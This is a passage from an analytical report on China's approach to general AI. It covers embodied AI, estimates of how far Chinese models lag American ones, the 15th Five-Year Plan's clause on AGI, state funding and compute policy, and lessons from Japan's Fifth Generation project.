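Embodied AI has much wider support in China. *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) quotes about a dozen scientists who favour it. One is Tan Tieniu, who helped propose the brain-inspired programme in 2016 and now calls embodied intelligence "the only way" for AI to develop sustainably.

Supporters argue that text is a second-hand record of the world, so a language model has to infer the meaning of words from other words. A robot can push a glass off a table and observe what happens. It can also keep collecting data as long as it operates and share the data with other robots.

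Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, has described how such a machine could improve itself, in an interview quoted by Zilan Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*. The process would run roughly as follows:

1. Developers build a "brain" that handles language and images and can judge physical situations.
2. They give it a body.
3. The machine uses a world model to predict what its actions will do. Such a model predicts the next state of the world instead of the next word.
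4. It acts, and the result comes back as a reward signal.
5. It adjusts itself in response and tries again.

Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, expects this kind of loop to take AI beyond human intelligence. He argues that a model can learn from existing data only what people have already expressed.

Today's robots are a long way from closing this loop. *Embodied AI* (Chang, Arcesati and Junusova, 2026), a study for the German research institute MERICS, reports that China produced about 12,800 humanoid robots in 2025, some 90% of the world's total. The founder of UBTech, a leading manufacturer, says humanoids in Chinese factories are only half as efficient as people. In most videos of robots dancing or kickboxing, engineers programmed the movements beforehand or controlled the robot remotely. The manufacturers also depend on chips and software from the American company Nvidia.

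Embodied AI is not really an alternative to language models either. Many robots now use a "vision-language-action" model, a design that Google DeepMind introduced. It uses a language model to interpret what the robot perceives, then turns the result into movements. Mu-ming Poo says that a language model can serve as a robot's brain, and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, expects large models to remain the foundation for embodied AI. If language models have a fundamental flaw, robots that rely on them may well share it.

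Hannas and colleagues themselves warn that embodiment will not automatically lead to AGI, and that much of the research may only produce more useful robots. Their paper counts show growing interest, with a peak in the second quarter of 2025, but the numbers are small. Tsinghua, the most prolific institution, published 43 papers on embodied AI in almost four years. The researchers also link a temporary rise in early 2023 to the opening of robot centres in Beijing and Shanghai, although by their own chronology the Beijing centre did not open until November of that year.

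### Whether China is hedging its bets

In both of their 2025 reports, Hannas and colleagues contrast a Western "monoculture" of language models with a Chinese strategy of following several routes at once. They warn that if language models do not lead to general AI, China will have other approaches to fall back on, while Western companies may have none.

To check whether the critics' research matched their public statements, analysts looked for papers since 2021 that mentioned both general AI and language models and had mainly Chinese authors. They found 35 in a CSET database and 43 more through web searches. The lead analyst rejected 15 as off topic. An expert reviewed the other 63 and highlighted 24 as examples of research on problems that keep language models from becoming general.

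This procedure can show that such research exists, but not how common it is. The expert chose papers because they fitted the description, and the researchers did not compare the number of these papers with the number of Chinese papers on making language models larger or better. Like CSET's 2023 study, theirs did not compare China with another country, so the 24 examples cannot show that China is more pluralist than the United States.

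Several of the papers are also odd evidence of a search for other routes. One surveys in-context learning, a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt. Another is about more efficient ways to adapt language models, and a third is about the opportunities that ChatGPT offers economists. Tang wrote one with Yang Zhilin, who later founded Moonshot AI, on controlling what a language model writes. Papers on the faults of language models don't necessarily show a search for alternatives either, because people often study a technology's faults when they intend to keep using it.

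Five of the quoted scientists wrote or co-wrote at least 11 of the 24 papers, and Zhu alone contributed to six. Hannas and colleagues reasonably say this adds authenticity to the scientists' statements. But it also means that the papers and the statements come largely from the same few people and should not count as separate evidence.

The alternatives are a hedge only if they can succeed where language models fail. Many of China's embodied systems use language models, and SpikingBrain was built from one of Alibaba's. Zeng's spiking networks and Zhu's agents are more independent, but they have shown much less. The contrast also oversimplifies the American side, since Google DeepMind is working on both robots and world models.

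Hannas and colleagues compare China's approach to its early investment in solar panels. China now makes at least 75% of the world's supply. But solar panels already worked, and China made them better and cheaper. No alternative route to human-level AI has yet been shown to work. At AGI-Next, Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads AI research at Tencent, said that Chinese researchers soon master anything that somebody has proved possible. He said they are more reluctant to work on problems that may have no solution, such as long-term memory and continual learning. Finding another route to general AI would require that kind of work.

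### Where the people, money and chips go

Academics' opinions are a poor guide to what China will build, because academics can easily favour several approaches to AI at once, whereas a chip that is training one model cannot train another.

The laboratories' decisions point towards language models. Tang told AGI-Next that in 2019 his laboratory paused its work on graph neural networks and knowledge graphs to concentrate on large models, although it was doing well internationally in both fields. Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, said that meeting existing commitments already took up most of his team's computing power. Companies are also competing for people who can build these models. NDTV reports that Alibaba hired a researcher from Google DeepMind to work on Qwen and that ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, hired another to lead its AI research.

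Embodied AI has substantial backing. Beijing's Haidian district had more than 90 companies developing large models in 2024, and Hannas and colleagues count 297 embodied AI companies there in their December 2025 report. Chang and colleagues describe government venture funds of 1 trillion yuan (about €120 billion) over 20 years for robotics and other new technologies. But these counts don't show how large the companies are, and the funds cover much more than robots. Qian thinks the government supports embodied AI mainly because China's workforce is shrinking, so most of this money may go to useful machines whether or not they bring general AI closer.

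The argument that China is hedging is therefore stronger for embodied AI than for brain-inspired AI, which has received far less money. The argument would be more convincing for both with figures for how much computing power each route receives.

Qian also suggests that the shortage of chips has influenced what Chinese scientists believe. If AGI depends mainly on computing power, China starts at a disadvantage, but if it depends on robots and physical data, China's factories become an advantage. American companies have an incentive to believe that computing power matters most. These incentives are a reason to treat both theories with some skepticism, though they don't make either one wrong.

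### What the builders say they want

Some Chinese companies have goals as ambitious as OpenAI's. Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, presents it as a pure research laboratory dedicated to AGI, according to *Red Lines*, Remler's (2026) report for the Center for a New American Security. A hedge fund owns DeepSeek, so it has less need than most start-ups to find customers quickly. Qian reports that DeepSeek has bet on three paths to AGI: mathematics and programming, natural language, and multimodality (combining text with images and other kinds of input).

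Alibaba's Wu has predicted an early form of artificial superintelligence. Tencent's Yao said at an event in 2026 that his own goal was to establish "a long-term AGI organisation" in China, as NDTV reports, citing CNBC. He also suggested there that China's advantage might lie in smaller, more efficient models for everyday tasks.

Statements like these can attract investors and recruits, and Zhang Peng described his self-improving robot shortly before Zhipu sold shares to the public. Other prominent figures play down AGI. Ren Zhengfei, the founder of Huawei, says China's priority is using AI to solve practical problems.

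The capabilities of a laboratory's models are better evidence of its progress than whether it talks about AGI. In February 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax, which many of its peers regard as purely commercial, said that AI was writing 80% of its new code. A state-backed institute in Shanghai claimed in 2025 that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. Many American researchers would call such work a step towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, but Qian points out that neither organisation used the term.

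### How far Chinese models trail American ones

The best Chinese models can now do much of the work that people pay American companies for. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 can handle many of the programming tasks behind Anthropic's rapid growth. By contrast, DeepSeek's R1 caused a sensation in January 2025 but, in their view, did no economically valuable work.

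Moonshot announced Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) reports in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that, of 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose, Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. A company can choose tests that suit its model, but Kimi K3 also came third on an index run by the independent firm Artificial Analysis, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

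Most estimates of the gap express it in months. For a model released on date *D* with a given score, the lag is:

lag = *D* − *T*

Here *T* is the date when a leading model first reached the same score. The blogger yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, applied this measure to the Artificial Analysis index. GLM-5.2 scored 51 points, a level that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. But the best American model by then, Fable 5, scored 60. The lag does not include how much the leading models have improved since *T*.

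Three organisations supply most of the other estimates. Epoch AI compares countries using its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It also compares open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which are available only through their developers. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests of Chinese models. DeepSeek published an estimate for its own V4 model, which the Council on Foreign Relations quotes in *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

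| Yardstick | Date | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average (4 to 14) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | January to May 2026 | Open and closed models | 4 months on average |
| US government tests | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the leading models | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own estimate | Spring 2026 | DeepSeek V4 and the leading models | 3 to 6 months |
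| Artificial Analysis index | June 2026 | GLM-5.2 and closed models | 3.4 months |
| Furniture assembly from photographs | September 2026 | Open and closed models | About 7 months |
| Epoch's index of cyber skills | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 and closed models | 6 to 7 months |

The September and October figures come from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The furniture test measures how well a model reasons about assembling IKEA products, so it gives some idea of the spatial understanding embodied AI would need.

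These comparisons do not all measure the same gap. Most of the leading open models are Chinese, but China also has closed models, and a few good open ones come from elsewhere. The comparisons cover only released models, so they miss any stronger ones that laboratories have not released. Developers may also benefit if the gap looks small, and an American agency that tests foreign rivals may benefit if it looks large.

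The measured gap also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot see, and concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Some of the difference may arise because the outside companies that run open models for the private tests do not always run them at full quality. If that factor is roughly right, the lags of three or four months on public indices would become six to eight months, close to the results for cyber skills and the CAISI estimate.

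Differences in score can be even more misleading. Stanford University's AI Index put the performance gap between the best American and Chinese models at only 2.7% (The Next Web, *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap*, 2026). Such a percentage depends on the scale of the test, and a small difference in average score can hide a large one on the hardest tasks. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points between open and closed models on its Capabilities Index, roughly the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart.

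The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart report that Kimi K3 performed significantly below the newest leading models in their preliminary tests of cyber skills (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). A model that trails the leaders can still be dangerous, however. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could build working attacks on the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each from security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users.

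The evidence suggests that the best Chinese models were about half a year behind the best released American ones during 2026, and perhaps somewhat further behind on unfamiliar or private tests.

### Scarce chips, distillation and open release

Half a year is a surprisingly short lag given the difference in resources. Remler cites an estimate that the United States would have more than ten times China's computing power if China imported no advanced chips. Lin put the current American advantage at ten to a hundred times.

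Matching a result takes less computing power than achieving it first, but general progress in algorithms explains only part of the difference. If the computation needed for a given result falls to a third each year, as Epoch AI's estimates imply, a developer who starts seven months later needs about half as much. The rest is probably because national totals include far more than the training of the best models. American companies use much of their computing power to serve customers and run experiments, and the followers can skip many of the experiments that failed.

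Chinese developers have also worked hard on efficiency. Yang told AGI-Next that Moonshot's training method had doubled what its models learn from a given amount of text, and that a new form of attention made them six to ten times as fast. Lin said that a company with plenty of chips has little reason to make such improvements. But he also said that American laboratories put a huge share of their computing power into research on the next generation of models, which his team could not do. The chip shortage therefore most harms the research that might find a new route to human-level AI.

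Better Chinese chips would help, but they take years to develop. Lin recalled that in 2021 Alibaba's chip designers asked him whether models would still be transformers in three years, the time they needed to produce a chip. He replied that he did not even know whether he would still be at Alibaba. Three years later he was still there and models were still transformers, and he now regrets not having encouraged the designers. Yao named lithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips, as a main bottleneck, and counted electricity supply among China's strengths.

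Distillation is another way to save computing power. A developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains another model to reproduce the answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller versions. Remler says that Chinese developers also do it with American models, without permission, and that this lets them close gaps they could not close with their own computing power. Outsiders can hardly tell how much of a model's ability comes from distillation. The method is much better suited to catching up than to taking the lead, because a developer can only copy answers that a stronger model has already given.

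Open release helps Chinese companies win users abroad even though they have less money and fewer chips. It also lets researchers everywhere, including competitors, study and improve the models. Lin said that Qwen released one of its smallest models because students could not afford to experiment on larger ones.

But open release can make China's position look stronger than it is. Tang told AGI-Next that people who see Chinese models leading the open rankings may think China has overtaken the United States, when the best American models are mostly closed. He said the gap "might still be widening". Epoch AI estimated that open models lagged the leading models by about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, too small a change to establish a trend. The gap in ability could still be widening, because a constant lag in months means a larger difference in ability when the leading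 models are improving faster.

### The odds of overtaking

At the same conference, the moderator asked four researchers how likely it was that the world's leading AI company would be Chinese in three to five years. In ChinaTalk's translation, Lin called it "a dangerous question" and, when pressed for a number, said 20%, which he considered "already very optimistic". The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* gives his answer as less than 20%, and Liu, in *China's AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals*, quotes him as saying "Below 20 percent".

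Yao thought the probability was "quite high", but he made it depend on progress in chipmaking, a stronger market for business software and more willingness to take risks. Neither he, Tang nor the fourth panellist, Yang Qiang of the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, gave a figure. Lin's estimate is one person's spontaneous answer, but it deserves more weight than most company statements because he was speaking against his employer's interest, to an audience that would have preferred optimism.

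The question was also about leadership, not whether any Chinese company would build human-level AI. If the lag stays at about half a year, a Chinese laboratory could reach human level soon after an American one without ever being ahead. This would change if AI sped up AI research enough for the leader to pull away, which the Council on Foreign Relations suggests may already be happening. Otherwise, when China reaches human-level AI depends mainly on when American companies do, and much less on which route Chinese scientists prefer.

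## What China's government has said it is aiming at

Chinese companies set their own goals for AI, but the government influences how much money and computing power they have to pursue them. The government's most authoritative statement about general AI is a twelve-character clause in the 15th Five-Year Plan, the national policy programme for 2026 to 2030, which China's legislature adopted in March 2026. It reads 探索通用人工智能发展路径, or "explore development paths for *tongyong rengong zhineng*". Translators differ on whether this term means artificial general intelligence or general-purpose AI.

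### The clause and its verb

In the Chinese text that Hubei Daily (2026) printed, the clause is in a chapter on the supply of computing power, algorithms and data. It ends a sentence that encourages innovation in multimodal AI, AI agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence (many agents working together). The next sentence is about promoting *tongyong da moxing* (通用大模型), "general-purpose large models", alongside models for particular industries.

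The drafters named no agency, budget, deadline or test for this exploration. Such details often come later, when ministries and provinces write their own plans to fit the national one. The choice of verb gives them an idea of how firm a commitment is. There is no official scale of verbs, so readers have to infer their strength from how the drafters use them elsewhere in the plan:

| Chinese wording | Translation | What it applies to |
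|---|---|---|
| 采取超常规措施……取得决定性突破 | Take extraordinary measures to achieve decisive breakthroughs | Chips, machine tools, basic software and other key technologies |
| 全面实施 | Fully implement | The "AI Plus" programme for spreading AI through the economy |
| 加快突破 | Speed up breakthroughs | Basic theory and core technologies of AI |
| 鼓励 | Encourage | Multimodal AI, agents, embodied AI and swarm intelligence |
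| 论证建设 | Assess the case for building | Ultra-large computing clusters |
| 探索 | Explore | Development paths for general AI |

The drafters also used "explore" for offshore computing centres, rules on who owns the output of AI, and spring and autumn holidays for schoolchildren. In each case officials can try something without promising a result. The consultancy Trivium China's *What China’s 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* interprets the verb as hedging, suggesting that the government is not yet convinced that scaling up current systems is the only route to more general AI and may not want to tie national strategy to a contested concept.

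A less noticed passage in the plan uses a stronger verb, setting the task of building "a brain-inspired general intelligence system". It appears in a box of frontier science projects, at the end of the entry on brain science, which is mostly about cognition and disease. The box's separate entry on AI covers chips, software, model design, interpretability and data, but not general AI. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments from a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy, the writer Johanna Costigan overlooks this passage when she calls the clause on exploration as close to a mention of AGI as the plan gets.

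Oddly, the plan uses firmer wording for brain-inspired AI, though Chinese machines of this kind have not yet shown an ability that ordinary networks lack. The most likely reason is that the China Brain Project already exists and runs until 2030, so the drafters could extend its list of tasks without deciding which route to general AI was best. The box does not define "general intelligence" or set a deadline for the system beyond the end of the plan.

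### The term in earlier documents

The State Council, China's cabinet, used *tongyong rengong zhineng* once in its 2017 plan for AI, in a list of theoretical research topics, as part of an item on data-driven mathematical models. The plan's measurable targets, including a core AI industry worth more than one trillion yuan by 2030, concerned the size of the industry and not what its machines could do. Trivium China calls the 2026 clause the first explicit reference to AGI in a major national policy document, which is right only if the same words meant something else in 2017.

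The Politburo, a group of about two dozen officials who lead the Communist Party, discussed the subject in April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. According to the official summary, it called for attention to developing *tongyong rengong zhineng*, a good environment for innovation, and precautions against the risks. The summary included no funding or target.

The following month, Beijing's city government issued measures to promote general AI. They offered developers help with computing power and training data, and listed brain-like and embodied intelligence among the "new paths" to general AI. This was more specific about possible routes than anything the national government had published. But like the Politburo's statement, the measures included no test for whether general AI had been achieved.

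In April 2025 Xi Jinping chaired a Politburo study session on AI. Qian reports that the speaker was Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University. In Zheng's view, AGI must not only process data but also sense its physical and social surroundings, act on them and adjust to them. The session shows that a scientist with an ambitious idea of general AI had access to China's leaders, but not that they adopted his idea.

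Four months later the State Council issued the "AI Plus" plan, *国务院关于深入实施“人工智能+”行动的意见* (2025). It focuses on using AI in science, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. Its main numerical targets are for adoption of new smart devices, AI agents and similar applications to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The passage with these targets does not specify what the percentages are a share of. In *China’s next five-year bet on AI*, written for the research institute MERICS shortly before the five-year plan appeared, Arcesati regards the targets as signals to officials and companies about where to direct their efforts.

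Local governments have begun to respond to those signals. In July 2026, Chongqing Municipal Government's *重庆市“十五五”人工智能发展规划（2026—2030年）* (2026) set goals of the same 90% adoption rate and a core AI industry worth more than 250 billion yuan by 2030. Officials' careers can depend on results they can report, which gives them a reason to care about adoption and revenue, whereas exploring paths to general AI produces no comparable figures.

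### "Artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI"

*Rengong zhineng* means artificial intelligence, and *tongyong* can mean general, universal or for general use. Chinese writers use *tongyong rengong zhineng* both for what Americans call AGI and for AI that has many uses, so translators have to decide from the context which is meant.

Costigan prefers the translation "general-purpose AI". She argues that the Chinese term describes a tool's range of uses, whereas American definitions of AGI usually compare a machine with human intelligence. The clause in the five-year plan makes no such comparison. The next sentence uses the same word, *tongyong*, to describe large models that already exist, and there "general-purpose" is clearly the right translation.

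The 2023 measures from Beijing's city government support her view. One heading treats large models as an example of *tongyong rengong zhineng* technology. If existing models belong in this category, the term cannot mean only machines that match people on most cognitive tasks.

Paul Triolo of the Asia Society Policy Institute, writing in the same DigiChina forum, translates the term as "artificial general intelligence". Qian argues for this translation more fully. She accepts that "general-purpose AI" was a safe translation in 2017, but points out that the 2026 plan treats general AI and general-purpose large models as separate tracks. The verb "explore" supports her point, because Chinese companies already build general-purpose models and would not need to look for paths to them.

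Qian also finds that the plan's vocabulary closely follows what Chinese scientists had been saying about AGI. Zhang Yaqin, the founding dean of an AI institute at Tsinghua University, had discussed swarms of agents and collective intelligence in a 2025 speech on AGI. In 2024, Zhou Bowen, who runs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, had described combining general and specialised models as a path to AGI. This suggests that the drafters listened to people who meant AGI when they said *tongyong rengong zhineng*. However, "agents" and "industry-specific models" are also ordinary commercial terms, so the overlap does not prove this.

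These arguments show that the 2026 clause probably refers to AI more general than today's language models, but not that this AI has to match human abilities. A robot that could do most household chores would be more general than a chatbot but still fall far short of researchers' definitions of human-level AI. "AGI" is therefore probably the better translation in the 2026 clause, as long as English readers do not assume the drafters had OpenAI's or Google DeepMind's definition in mind.

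Costigan also infers from the word "pathways" that officials regard general AI as a longer-term goal. The translators supplied the plural, because Chinese nouns do not distinguish between one path and several. But the government's work report for 2026 better supports her conclusion, since it sets priorities for a single year and, as she notes, does not mention AGI.

### Three views of the government's aim

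Hannas and colleagues at CSET take official interest in general AI most seriously. They believe China is genuinely trying to reach it, and by several routes at once. Some of the plan's wording fits this view. The chapters on science and industry, as printed in Hubei Daily, call for new ways to choose and fund "non-consensus" projects, meaning research whose value experts dispute. They also call for officials to explore a variety of technical routes in "future industries", which include embodied AI and brain-computer interfaces.

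These provisions could help scientists such as Zhu Songchun and Zeng Yi, who doubt that language models will lead to general AI. But the future industries also include nuclear fusion and sixth-generation mobile networks, and the plan presents all of them as new sources of economic growth. A government could fund embodied AI to make factories more productive, even if it had no interest in human-level AI.

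Other analysts think that the government's priority is to spread AI through the economy. According to the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push*, the plan puts practical use across the economy ahead of an exclusive focus on frontier research. Arcesati says the leadership hopes to use AI to raise productivity, rejuvenate old industries and cope with an ageing population, though she doubts that it can do all of this. Qian reports that Gong Ke, who leads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, considers it more important to bring AI to everyone than to chase AGI.

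China's leaders give priority to adoption, but they also see AI as more than an ordinary technology. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics counts 52 mentions of AI in the new plan, compared with six in the previous one. He also finds that the new plan, like the American government's AI plan, treats the technology as crucial to strategic competition. These findings show how much AI matters to the government, but they don't help determine whether it wants human-level AI or widespread use of existing systems.

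A third view is that the government has not decided. *Chasing artificial general intelligence* (2025), by the consultancy Sinolytics, found that China had not officially made AGI a national goal, although officials and companies were discussing it more often. In 2026, Qian called Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning that it is interested in AGI but has not made it the centre of its strategy. Costigan similarly thinks that officials have accepted AGI as worth researching but have not staked the country's future on it.

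These views are partly compatible, since a government can put adoption first and still pay for research on general AI. The real disagreement is about how much else it would give up for human-level AI. Its choices about money, chips and secrecy should therefore be more informative than its vocabulary:

| | If Beijing gives priority to human-level AI | If it puts adoption first | If it is undecided |
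|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | Large, lasting funds reserved for general AI | Subsidies for buying, selling and using AI | Modest grants for competing approaches |
| Chips | The best chips reserved for a few research teams | Chips spread among companies and their customers | Studies of large clusters, with no decision to build them |
| Secrecy | The strongest models and methods kept private | Models released so that others can use them | Companies left to decide |

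### Where the money goes

Most of the visible support goes to AI adoption and Chinese suppliers. Trivium China reports that the government is adding AI-powered devices to its 2026 subsidies for consumer goods. In the DigiChina forum, Charles Sun of Yale University describes a Ministry of Finance proposal to discount the price of domestic products by 20% when officials compare bids. A Chinese bid of 100 million yuan would count as 80 million and beat a foreign bid of 90 million. Some data centres that use Chinese AI chips have reportedly had their electricity costs cut by as much as half.

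Banks are also lending more. Triolo reports that loans to small and medium-sized technology companies had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, and that some large banks aim to increase their lending to innovative companies by around 30%. Only part of this lending goes to AI. Lenders generally want borrowers who can repay within a few years, which favours products with customers over research that may have no results for a decade.

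Neither the national clause on general AI nor the box on brain-inspired intelligence comes with a budget. The government can be much more specific when it has settled on a research programme, as in its 2021 call for proposals for the China Brain Project (*脑科学与类脑研究重大项目2021年度项目申报指南*), which set a budget and listed research topics. The lack of a similar programme for general AI is evidence that it is not a top priority. It is weaker evidence against a modest effort, which ministries and cities could fund through ordinary grants and institutes.

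Qian found that state-backed laboratories present AGI research as a contribution to AI Plus, particularly when it involves agents or scientific discovery. Some money that officials meant for AI adoption may therefore support work on general AI. A laboratory may also call ordinary research a step towards AGI to make it sound more ambitious.

The heaviest spending is probably on semiconductors. Arcesati cites a Bloomberg report that the government plans up to 500 billion yuan (about €60 billion) in additional subsidies for chip companies. The subsidies would make sense under all three views, because China needs chips both to train advanced models and to run existing ones for hundreds of millions of users. The government is also determined to depend less on the United States, and would be even if nobody expected human-level AI.

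### How the government allocates computing power

China's government is building a national network to pool computing power and send work to underused data centres, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China explains in the DigiChina forum. Local governments had built many of these centres without checking whether there was enough electricity or demand. The government also wants organisations to move from their own servers to large cloud providers. Only about 28% of computing in China uses the cloud, according to a state-backed research institute, compared with about 60% in the United States.

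This policy is better suited to adoption than to a race for human-level AI. Idle chips in scattered data centres are of limited use for training a leading model, which usually requires thousands of advanced chips with very fast connections between them. They are much more useful for running finished models, because each request is a fairly small, separate task.

The ultra-large clusters in the plan could be used for training, but so far the plan only calls for officials to assess whether they are justified. If the government decided to build one and reserve much of it for a team working on general AI, that would be stronger evidence of its intentions than another reference to AGI. Even then, the cluster might mainly serve commercial customers. Arcesati expects the government to allow some foreign chips for advanced work while Chinese manufacturers catch up, which would help leading laboratories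 whatever their goals.

The plan also says that companies leading state research projects are to have more freedom to choose technical routes, partners and how to spend the money. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at CSET, explains in the DigiChina forum that officials are trying to close the gap between discoveries in state institutions and their commercial use. Sun adds that the government makes it profitable for firms to follow its priorities, rather than ordering them to build particular models.

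This arrangement means the government's aim matters less. DeepSeek can pursue AGI because its founder wants to, while benefiting from policies meant to make chips cheaper or spread AI through industry. A Chinese company could therefore reach human-level AI even if the government had never made it a priority, or fail despite strong government support if the chips or the method were inadequate.

### Openness and the possibility of a secret project

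China's leading companies have released many of their best models for anyone to download. According to Chorzempa, the government's 2026 work report praised Chinese models for their role in open-source AI and promised more support for developers who share their work. The government would have good reason to restrict these models if it saw them as the decisive step towards a strategic weapon. Its support for open release suggests that it currently values widespread use and influence more than secrecy, although Chorzempa notes that the plan leaves companies free to keep future models closed.

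Qian also rejects the idea that China has an AGI equivalent of the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme that built the first atomic bombs. She describes Chinese interest in AGI as a movement that began among scientists and companies and has gradually gained influence with the leadership. The plan's language and Zheng's briefing to the Politburo are consistent with this account. However, public documents are poor evidence against a secret project, since officials would leave it out of them.

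A secret effort large enough to rival the leading American companies would be difficult to hide completely. It would need many scarce chips, a lot of electricity and many experts, who might suddenly stop publishing. Neither Qian nor the DigiChina contributors report such signs. A small secret programme would be much easier to hide, but much less likely to overtake companies with far more computing power.

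The evidence up to late 2026 best fits a government that puts AI adoption first and keeps general AI as an option. CSET's claim that China is doing genuine research on several routes to general AI can still be true, because it describes what scientists and institutes are doing. A stronger claim about the national government's aims would be justified if Beijing dedicated enough chips and money to that research to delay its plans for adoption.

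### The dialogue with the United States

In September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to further talks about AI. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that Washington announced a channel for handling AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with the next exchange due by November. Washington said both governments had agreed to the name. China's statement a day later called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as The Express Tribune reports in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (2026).

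Beijing also said that it valued Washington's use of "super intelligence", so the difference is not a public disagreement. Beijing's own wording fits its usual caution about ambitious terms for AI. The talks are weak evidence that China is trying to build superintelligence, because a government that expected only American companies to succeed would have at least as much reason to want a warning when something went wrong.

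## How much a declared state goal should change a forecast

The results of earlier state technology goals give forecasters some idea of how much weight to put on the clause about general AI in China's current five-year plan. Japan's government set out in 1982 to build computers that could reason and hold a conversation, and ten years later it had fallen well short. China broadly met its goals in about half of the ten branches of advanced manufacturing that its government set out to lead in 2015.

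### Japan's plan for a reasoning computer

In 1979 a committee of Japanese professors and engineers, which the Ministry of International Trade and Industry helped to organise, began a two-year study of what computers should be able to do in the 1990s. The study's conclusions are in the *Preliminary Report on Study and Research on Fifth-Generation Computers 1979-1980* (1981) from the Japan Information Processing Development Center (JIPDEC), a non-profit body backed by government and industry.

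The committee wanted a "fifth generation" of computers to follow four that differed mainly in their hardware, from vacuum tubes to dense silicon chips. The intelligence of the new machines would "approach that of a human being". The committee also thought that Japan no longer needed to chase more advanced countries and should begin to lead. It planned prototypes for 1990 and gave unusually precise targets:

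| Ability | Final target |
|---|---|
| Translation | 100,000 words at 90% accuracy, for at most 30% of a human translator's cost |
| Spoken conversation | About 10,000 words, with natural conversation |
| Answering specialist questions | At least 5,000 words and 10,000 rules of inference |
| The board game Go | Amateur grade 1 |
| Finding one of 100,000 stored pictures | A tenth of a second on average |
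| Reasoning speed | 100 million to 1 billion logical inferences per second |

A logical inference is a single reasoning step, such as concluding that an animal is a mammal because it is a whale and all whales are mammals. Computers of the time could perform 10,000 to 100,000 of these per second, so the committee wanted at least a thousandfold improvement.

The project was based on logic programming, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer works out what follows from them. Engineers planned to store human knowledge in this form and design hardware in which many processors drew conclusions at once. They had a fairly clear idea of how to build the hardware, but nobody knew whether enough rules and fast enough inference would let a computer converse.

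### What the Fifth Generation delivered

A new research institute, ICOT, ran the project from 1982 to 1992. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, puts the investment at 54.15 billion yen (about $417 million) and the staff at around 100 young engineers. Hardware development was slow. A critic quoted in the Los Angeles Times (1989) pointed out that the machine had 64 processors, although the Japanese had first spoken of 1,000.

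By 1992 the institute had about 1,000 processors in total. ICOT's *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* claims the most powerful symbol processing in the world, along with a parallel programming language called KL1 and an operating system called PIMOS. The parallel machines ran suitable problems dozens to hundreds of times as fast as a single processor. The institute had also built programs for legal reasoning and theorem proving. The 1981 committee had wanted translation and conversation by 1990, but the overview mentions natural language processing only as one of the fields where engineers would later apply the technology.

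Bibel (1992), a German computer scientist who evaluated the project from outside, praised its use of logic as a single framework for designing machines and software together in *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*. The New York Times reported the same week, in a story that Watkins reprints in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*, that the project had missed many of its goals and not produced technology that Japan's computer industry wanted. The government was offering the software free to anyone, including foreigners. Both judgments can be correct, because Bibel assessed the research and the newspaper assessed its usefulness to industry.

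The newspaper's only explanation for the failure was that the industry had moved in another direction. Two changes probably mattered most. Manufacturers sold so many ordinary microprocessors that they could afford to improve them very quickly, and specialised logic machines could not keep up. Researchers later made much faster progress with programs that learned from examples than with hand-written rules, which handled the exceptions and ambiguities of ordinary language badly.

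Others eventually reached several of the targets. In 1992 no Go program played at the level of amateur grade 1, but in 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat one of the world's best professionals. Language models now translate and converse far better than the committee had asked for, using neural networks, which had no important place in the Japanese plan. The planners were right that these abilities were possible, but wrong about when, how and where they would be achieved.

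### The record of Made in China 2025

In 2015, China's government announced Made in China 2025, a plan to move its manufacturers into more advanced products and reduce their dependence on foreign technology. An official advisory body then consulted 48 academics and over 400 people from industry and published a roadmap with more than 250 targets. The government calls the roadmap non-binding, although senior officials endorsed it.

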